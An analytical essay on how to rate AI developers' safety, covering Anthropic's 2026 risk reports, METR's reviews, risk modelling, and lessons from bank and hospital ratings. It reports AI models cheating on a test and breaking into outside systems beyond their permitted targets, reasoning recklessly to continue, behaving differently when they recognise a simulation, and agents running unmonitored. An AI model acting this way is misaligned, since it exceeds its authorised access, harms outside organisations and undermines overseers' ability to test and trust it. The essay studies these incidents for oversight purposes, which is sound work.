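The August report also disclosed a gap in a control that Anthropic had already relied on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons did not cover about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, who exchanged 133 million messages with the models during that time. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

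When Anthropic published its February ratings, it did not know that the filters had been off for these users for about nine months. Careful reasoning about how well the filters work would not have corrected this factual mistake.

A filter's coverage can matter more than its quality. If a filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests it checks, and 1% of all dangerous requests come through a route it doesn't cover, then about 2% get through (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), twice what the filter's test results suggest. Cutting the filter's miss rate to 0.1% would reduce the total only to 1.1%, whereas covering the missing route would reduce it to 1%.

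The practical danger was probably small. If one user in a million wants help with an attack, a group of 50,000 contains 0.05 such people on average, and a company can trace its contractors more easily than the public. But someone who badly wanted an unfiltered model might try to become a contractor. A rater should not give credit for a filter until the developer has listed every route to its models and provided logs showing that the filter works on each. According to thezvi, the same report disclosed that some agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, which this check might also have caught.

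### METR's five reviews

METR has agreed with Anthropic's verdict every time, but it has not always accepted the argument for it.

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR redacted and complete drafts of the report, its internal review, and written answers to questions. METR also interviewed staff, and it agreed with the overall verdict (METR, 2025). This was the easiest case of the five, because the models were the least capable.

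The report on Opus 4.6 was harder to assess. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on a complete copy, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. For a later draft, METR also saw a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there could be more.

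METR was harsher about the section on automated research in the February *Risk Report*. Anthropic relied heavily on a staff survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

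The fourth review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered August's argument on misalignment. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

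The fifth review, published on November 5, covered August's section on automated research and drew on internal data from METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models of July 15 might already have crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, went further, judging from METR's study that AI had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but attributed this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models.

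Agreement on all five verdicts is less reassuring than it sounds. While Anthropic held a veto, the public could see only the reviews that the company was willing to release. METR and Anthropic may also have agreed less because of the arguments than because both already believed that current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That belief is reasonable, but if both started from it, METR's verdicts are not an independent check on Anthropic's.

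METR was also more confident about Opus 4.6 because people had already been using it for weeks without a major incident. This is very weak evidence, since a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year would still get through its first month without one about 99% of the time.

The record was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in by a Claude model, beyond the cases disclosed in July, which affected three organisations. An early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January 2026, before either of the February reports came out. Anthropic's July search missed the break-in, and the company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The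 break-in happened in a faulty test, not in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote, but it does show that "no major incidents" meant little in March.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, can also order an external review of a risk report. thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic would have less influence over the scope of a review that the Trust ordered.

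### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly rate models, while Anthropic's reports come closer to rating the company. OpenAI publishes system cards with major releases, which state whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. Each level calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind reports whether a model has reached its "critical capability levels". A rater can use both companies' results as evidence of inherent risk, but they don't measure the risk left after safeguards.

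METR has provided some outside review at OpenAI. It evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks before the model's release in November 2025 (METR, 2025), and later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release too. But assessments tied to a release miss models that a company keeps internal. Anthropic's August report does cover such a model, Model 2.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how outsiders were involved. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risk from their internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice must assess four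 dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and send the EU's AI Office a report by the time they release a model. The Code accepts ratings in words or numbers, and neither SB 53 nor the Code sets the acceptable level of risk.

### Can "low" become a number?

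People can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the odds it describes. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic's "very low" is at least as vague. It could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, and an insurer would charge a thousand times more to cover the first risk.

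Ratings given in words also make changes hard to follow. rud.is reports that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" in August, though with less confidence because the best tests had become too easy. METR, however, gives February's rating as "very low". If both ratings were numbers, a reader could tell whether the risk had changed.

Scenario modelling is one way to produce numerical estimates. An analyst describes a specific route to harm, breaks it into steps and estimates each one from data or, where there is none, from expert judgement. SaferAI, the nonprofit that also scores safety frameworks, published nine such models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025, all of which follow the same steps.

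The analyst first specifies who attacks whom and by what method, then estimates the harm without AI from four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The analyst works out the chance of success from the stages of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve test problems of a given difficulty. SaferAI used a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates separately, read each other's reasons and revise. It also had language models play the part of experts. Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to get a spread of possible results.

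As an invented example, suppose that 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly harm is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $50 million. If the experts think that a new model would raise the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the harm becomes 120 × 15 × 0.08 × $1 million, or $144 million. Few people would guess without doing the multiplication that the harm nearly triples when no single quantity rises by more than 60%.

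The errors also multiply. If the experts could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction on each of those three quantities, the result could in theory be anywhere from $18 million to about $1.15 billion. The extremes are improbable because all three errors would have to go the same way, and the simulation estimates how improbable they are. But it treats the errors as independent unless someone sets it up differently, and experts who share a mistaken view of AI will tend to be wrong in the same direction on all three quantities.

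The method suits cybercrime, which has happened often enough to provide a baseline, much better than sabotage by a company's own models, for which nobody has a yearly count. thezvi accepts Anthropic's formula for misalignment as true by definition but doubts that anyone could measure its terms. That is a good reason not to trust a figure such as 0.14% to two digits, but a weaker reason to refuse numbers altogether, because "very unlikely" is also an estimate, just a vaguer one. Publishing a range would let others check whether the parts support the verdict, and would show that the answer depends mainly on claim 3.

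Once risk is expressed as a number, people can also ask how much is acceptable. American nuclear regulators aim for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor. If the invented example's total of 0.14% were a yearly figure, it would be 14 times that target, and a catastrophe from AI could be far worse than a damaged core. If 12 developers each ran that risk every year for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%.

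Developers currently set their own limits and can change them. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological weapons between its February and August reports. According to thezvi, the weapons threshold now depends only on whether AI can replace scarce human experts, not on other ways it might help. The new wording may be better, but a limit that a company can rewrite as its models approach it does little to restrain the company. A regulator could set the limits instead, but it would have to defend them in public, which may be why no regulator has set them.

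### What carrying on implies

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that opposes the race to build superhuman AI, argue that developers' safety frameworks imply more confidence than the evidence justifies. Most frameworks call for testing for dangerous abilities, adding safeguards when a test finds one, and continuing development. This plan works only if the company has listed the right dangers, its tests reveal them in time, the safeguards hold, and the company would stop if they failed.

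If these four are independent, someone 90% sure of each would be only 66% sure of all of them (0.9^4). There is evidence against each: SaferAI's low scores for finding unknown risks, the early signs that never reached OpenAI's leaders, Anthropic's unfiltered contractors, and the weakened promises to pause.

The best reply is that a failure of the plan is rarely a catastrophe, because today's models are not capable enough to cause one. None of the failures just listed led to one. If only one failure of the plan in 200 led to disaster, the risk in the example would be 34% × 0.5%, or about 0.17%. On this view, a developer needs to know that its current models are safe enough and to check again before the next ones, but doesn't need to be confident about its whole framework for years ahead.

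This is a fair defence of Anthropic's verdicts so far, and METR's reviews support it. But it depends on the checks keeping up with the models, and the August report doesn't forecast beyond July 15. The defence also weakens as the models improve, because it relies more on the models' limits than on the company's safeguards. MIRI's criticism fully applies to a developer that plans to continue once its models no longer have those limits.

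Developers also reply that stopping alone would achieve little, because a competitor would build the same thing. Anthropic's August report therefore estimates both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to what other companies already cause. The added risk is legitimate to report, and a board might reasonably consider it. It cannot replace the total, because every developer can cite the others' risk to justify its own, and the people who would suffer from a catastrophe bear the risk from all of them.

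## Have ratings made in advance predicted failures?

Nobody has yet shown that safety ratings of AI developers predict their failures, and for years there will probably be too few failures to test whether they do. Banks and hospitals have longer records, and studies comparing their ratings with later outcomes suggest what makes a rating informative.

A score's predictive validity is how well it predicts a later outcome. A rating of AI developers has predictive validity if the developers rated riskier later fail more often than others with equal exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could happen, such as the hours that agents spend working with a way to reach the internet. Without adjusting for exposure, a developer could appear safer just because it did less.

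### Why AI cannot supply the test yet

Suppose raters sort developers into two groups, and each developer's true yearly chance of a serious failure is 10% in the riskier group and 2% in the safer one. These would be very good ratings. If each group has five developers, the chance of seeing no failures in four years (20 developer-years) is 0.9^20, or 12%, for the riskier group and 0.98^20, or 67%, for the safer one.

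| Result after 20 developer-years in each group | Chance |
|---|---|
| The riskier group has had more failures | 77% |
| Both groups have had the same number | 17% |
| The safer group has had more failures | 6% |

So excellent ratings would look useless or backwards almost a quarter of the time. Even when the riskier group did worse, the gap would seldom convince a sceptic. If five failures occurred and the groups were equally risky, all five would fall in the worse-rated group only about 2% of the time, so that result would be fairly good evidence for the ratings. But with true rates of 10% and 2%, a result at least that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard would take about 130 developer-years in each group, or 22 years of data from twelve companies.

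Ratings are also hard to test when companies act on them. If a bad grade leads a board to fix the problem, the failure never happens and the grade looks wrong. For example, if warnings cut the failure rate of companies rated risky from 10% to 2%, and companies rated safe also fail 2% of the time, the ratings would seem worthless even though they had prevented four in five failures in the riskier group. A fair test therefore needs a record of what each company changed after its rating.

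### Bank examiners and a statistical model

Enough American banks failed in the late 1980s to properly test whether ratings made in advance predicted failure. Government examiners visited each bank and scored its capital, asset quality (including loans), management, earnings and liquidity (how easily it could meet sudden withdrawals). They then gave it an overall grade from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), called a CAMEL rating after the initials of the five areas.

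Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, compared these ratings with a statistical model that used only public accounts. They fitted the model to banks' accounts from the end of 1985 and the failures that followed, using seven ratios such as overdue loans as a share of assets. They then ranked 9,880 banks in two ways, by the risk the model predicted from accounts at the end of 1987 and by their latest CAMEL rating. They compared both rankings with the 244 failures that occurred among these banks between April 1988 and March 1990.

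They scored each method by the share of failures that occurred among the 10% of banks it ranked worst. Picking banks at random would catch 10% of failures.

| Age of the examiners' ratings | Banks | Failures caught by the ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
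| All of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any age | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings predicted failure very well, but old ones did much worse. The ratings and the model ranked the same banks in every row, and the model did not get worse as older cases were added, so those banks were not simply harder to judge. In the published version of the study, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), Cole and Gunther report that the decline is noticeable from the second or third quarter after an examination.

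Even the best predictions here were probabilities. Of the 988 banks in the model's worst tenth, about 215 (22%) failed, compared with about 0.3% of all the other banks. A bank in the worst tenth was therefore about 65 times as likely to fail as one outside it. Yet nearly four in five banks in that tenth survived, so a good rating could look wrong if judged by a single survivor.

The model's advantage came from the comparable accounts that every bank had to file each quarter. Cole and Gunther point out that examiners made banks admit to bad loans, which corrected the accounts the model used. The two also expected examiners to be better at noticing new kinds of trouble that had not yet reached the accounts. For AI developers, the equivalent would be standard quarterly filings, with figures such as the number of agents running internally and the share that monitoring covers, and inspections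 to check that the filings are accurate.

AI developers cannot soon have a model that predicts failures from past ones, because such models typically need 50 to 100 failures to learn from. Even in American banking, no more than 20 banks failed a year from the mid-1930s to the early 1980s. When failures became rare again in 1993, Cole and Gunther could no longer run a meaningful test. They also doubted that a model trained on data from the 1980s would work in later decades, and AI changes faster than banking.

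Failures are also harder to predict further ahead. In its history of the 1980s banking crisis, the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, concludes that risk characteristics are the best guide to failure rates in the long run. A rater of AI developers could similarly judge the next few months by current safeguards, and the years after that by inherent risk, such as the pace of capability growth.

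### Hospitals with and without a private seal

American hospitals must pass inspection to receive payment from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. About three in four pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, and a state agency reviews the rest. In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state review, using about 4.2 million Medicare admissions from 2014. They adjusted for differences in patients' health and in hospitals' size and location.

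| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State review |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the strict statistical threshold that the researchers set because they were testing several outcomes. Patients rated their experience slightly better at the state-reviewed hospitals. Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. That is a little too strong, since the medical death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower at accredited hospitals, or four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.8 points. But hospitals with more money are probably more likely to seek accreditation, which would tend to exaggerate its benefit.

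The study tested whether private accreditation gives patients more information than the state's review does, and found that it adds hardly any. This does not show that inspection is useless, because inspectors visited both groups. One likely reason for the result is that accreditors looked mainly at whether a hospital had the right staff, policies and procedures, and less at how its patients fared. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is a fair defence of accreditation as a way to improve particular procedures, but it does not help someone who wants to use accreditation to choose the hospital where they are least likely to die.

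Pass-or-fail results are another weakness. Three-quarters of hospitals hold the seal, so it can't be used to tell those hospitals apart, and Lam and colleagues note that death rates vary widely among them. Finer grades may work better. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of earlier research, lists studies in which hospitals that complied closely with the standards had lower mortality than those that complied poorly. Of the review's studies of patient outcomes, 15 reported a benefit from accreditation, five reported none, and no study found harm overall. Journals' preference for positive findings may explain some of this, but the evidence on accreditation is clearly more favorable than one study suggests.

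Inspections also change what inspectors see. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared death rates for patients admitted during the Joint Commission's unannounced visits and in other weeks. At major teaching hospitals, 5.93% of patients admitted during a visit died, against 6.41% at other times. Across all 1,984 hospitals, the figures were 7.03% and 7.21%, according to Healthcare Dive. Lam and colleagues report that mortality returned to its usual level after the inspectors left.

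Staff evidently took more care while inspectors were present, so a rating based on that week describes the hospital at its best. An assessor who spends a week at an AI developer should expect staff there to be more careful too, and should rely more on records from before the visit. The result also suggests that outside attention can save lives, even if the resulting rating predicts little.

### A good record of the wrong thing

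In April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a well, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. In the previous seven years, no worker on the rig had been injured badly enough to miss work.

That record was an achievement, but personal injuries mostly come from slips, falls and dropped equipment, while blowouts come from bad cement, misread pressure tests and decisions to keep going. Preventing falls does not necessarily make the well safer. If rigs heading for a blowout are as likely to have a clean injury record as other rigs, the record can't be used to predict blowouts. It may even do harm if it persuades managers that the whole operation is under control.

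The distinction applies to AI developers, whose most easily measured failures are a chatbot's offensive or dangerous answers. The AI Safety Index, for instance, includes four benchmark suites for such answers among its indicators of current harms. A developer whose model refuses every dangerous request from the public may still run it on a test network that someone mistakenly left connected to the internet. An indicator helps predict a disaster only if the two share a cause, and the rater should be able to name that cause.

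### The break-ins of 2026

The break-ins during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are the closest thing so far to a trial of AI developers' ratings. The two cases differed in seriousness. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on the test and escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models went through a connection left open by mistake and used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

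In July, Anthropic argued that the models in its own case had mostly believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Tests of ratings therefore depend on when the event is scored. A rater in July would have recorded a mistake in setting up a network, while one scoring it two months later would have recorded misbehaving models as well.

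The published grades did not indicate that these two companies in particular would have such failures. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, which used evidence from before the disclosures, they ranked first and second of nine companies, with a C+ and a C. OpenAI scored highest in the risk assessment domain, but its failure happened during a test.

The written comments were more useful than the grades. The index advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company, and a model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the damage in July. However, the index gave advice to all nine companies, and with so many recommendations, one could have proved relevant by luck.

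METR's May assessment came closer to predicting the failures. It found small rogue deployments plausible inside four companies, but it did not single out these two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was "far more severe than I expected". Anthropic says that its own tests before release "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this serious.

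### Do the incidents refute the grades?

The two companies that disclosed break-ins in July were also the top two in the index. If grades were unrelated to which companies made such disclosures, the chance of this would be 1 in 36. Differences in how capable the companies' models are, how widely they are used, and how open the companies are about incidents explain this better than a link between good grades and bad conduct.

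Capability matters because Mistral and DeepSeek, which got an F each, may have models too weak to do what OpenAI's agents did.

Use and testing both give a developer more chances to have an incident, and testing also earns it marks in the index. A break-in during a hacking test, for example, can happen only if the developer runs hacking tests. A company that never tested its models' dangerous abilities would lose marks but have no such break-ins.

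Which failures become known depends on how open developers are. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, says in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) that nobody knows how common hacking by AI models is. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests* (Daily Sabah) reports that Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies AI hacking, told reporters he suspected other leading companies had missed incidents or kept them quiet.

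Two invented developers show how far these factors can distort a count:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in a year | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures per 100,000 runs | 1 | 10 |
| Failures in the year | 10 | 5 |
| Share that the developer finds and publishes | 80% | 10% |
| Average number of known incidents | 8 | 0.5 |

Developer B fails ten times as often per run, but Developer A has 16 times as many known incidents. A's better grade for safeguards would be correct, but A would still be the more dangerous company overall, with twice as many failures. Anyone who read the grade as a forecast of failures would be misled.

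Openness is a better excuse for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic's break-ins might never have come to light without its own search. Hugging Face itself detected the attack by OpenAI's models and announced it before OpenAI realised its models were responsible, so that case would probably have become public however open OpenAI was.

But a defender of the grades could use these explanations to dismiss any incident, so there should be some result that would count as evidence against the grades. One would be finding more failures per run at the companies with better grades when several developers' logs are searched using the same method.

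A developer's failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in about 141,000, or one in 23,500. After a seventh was discovered, a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, which makes the rate one in 69 million. Both rates are accurate, but they differ by a factor of almost 3,000, so raters would have to agree on which runs to count before comparing companies.

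### Writing to the criteria

A published rating also changes what it measures, because companies learn what earns marks. Hospitals have had help with this for years, and Lam and colleagues report that private accreditors advise them on how to prepare for an inspection.

Suppose a rating scheme has ten criteria. Six require written policies, which are easy to produce, and four require measured results, such as how often a filter misses dangerous requests. A careful developer meets five of the written criteria and three of the measured ones, while a careless developer meets two and one, so they score 8 and 3. The raters then publish the criteria, and both developers write all the missing policies. Their scores become 9 and 7, and the gap shrinks from five points to two although neither company has changed how it works. On the measured criteria alone, their scores stay at 3 and 1.

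Some attempts to raise a score bring real improvements. A whistleblower policy that a company writes only for the marks may still protect an employee who later relies on it. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has improved its practices or only its documents. Meta's rise in the index, for example, followed a fuller framework and could reflect either.

Bank ratings are harder to game because examiners can check the books and order changes. AI raters mostly lack such powers, but they can give more weight to results that are hard to fake. They can also publish the standard while keeping secret which records they will sample. Changing the criteria every year would make AI ratings harder to game, but it would also make trends harder to follow. The summer index kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which helps readers track a company over time but also helps companies prepare.

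### Near misses

Serious failures are too rare to test a rating quickly, but near misses, in which a safeguard fails and little or no harm follows, are more common. Airlines have long collected reports of near misses to find weaknesses before they cause a crash.

Counting near misses could make it much faster to test ratings. Suppose near misses are 50 times as common as serious failures, so that the riskier developers in the earlier example have five a year each and the safer ones have one. After only two developer-years in each group, the riskier group would have had more near misses about 99% of the time. The riskier group had more serious failures only 77% of the time after 20 developer-years.

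Near misses can stand in for disasters only if they have the same causes, which rules out minor incidents with unrelated causes. An agent getting around its network restrictions is a good example of a useful near miss, since an agent trying to do serious harm might need the same skill. The early signs at OpenAI in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, were a near miss of this kind.

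The other condition is honest reporting, which is not met at present. Suppose the riskier developers record only a fifth of their near misses and the safer ones record nine in ten. Over two developer-years, the riskier group would report an average of two out of ten near misses and the safer group 1.8 out of two, so the groups would look alike. If raters also took marks off for each report, developers would soon record even fewer. It would be better to give credit for reporting and to have outsiders count the near misses.

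METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder, an investigation would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive anyone, and whether particular training runs had taught them the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, which is slow for a company about to release its next model, so METR also suggests narrower first reports.

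Raters could also recreate near misses. Anthropic built a hacking exercise, modelled on its worst incident, whose solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind that incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Putting every developer's models through the same exercise would expose them all to the same situation. But the newer models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so the results may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic also wrote the exercise after the incident, and its earlier tests had included nothing like it, so existing tests may also miss the next kind of failure.

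Recreating an incident tests a model, but a rating covers a whole company. One measure that covers the company is how long someone with authority takes to understand an event after it happens. Anthropic took about three months to discover its April break-ins and about seven to discover the one from January. Raters could compare these delays without knowing how many events each company had. A company that never notices an event has no delay to report, so an assessor would have to plant harmless events and time the response.
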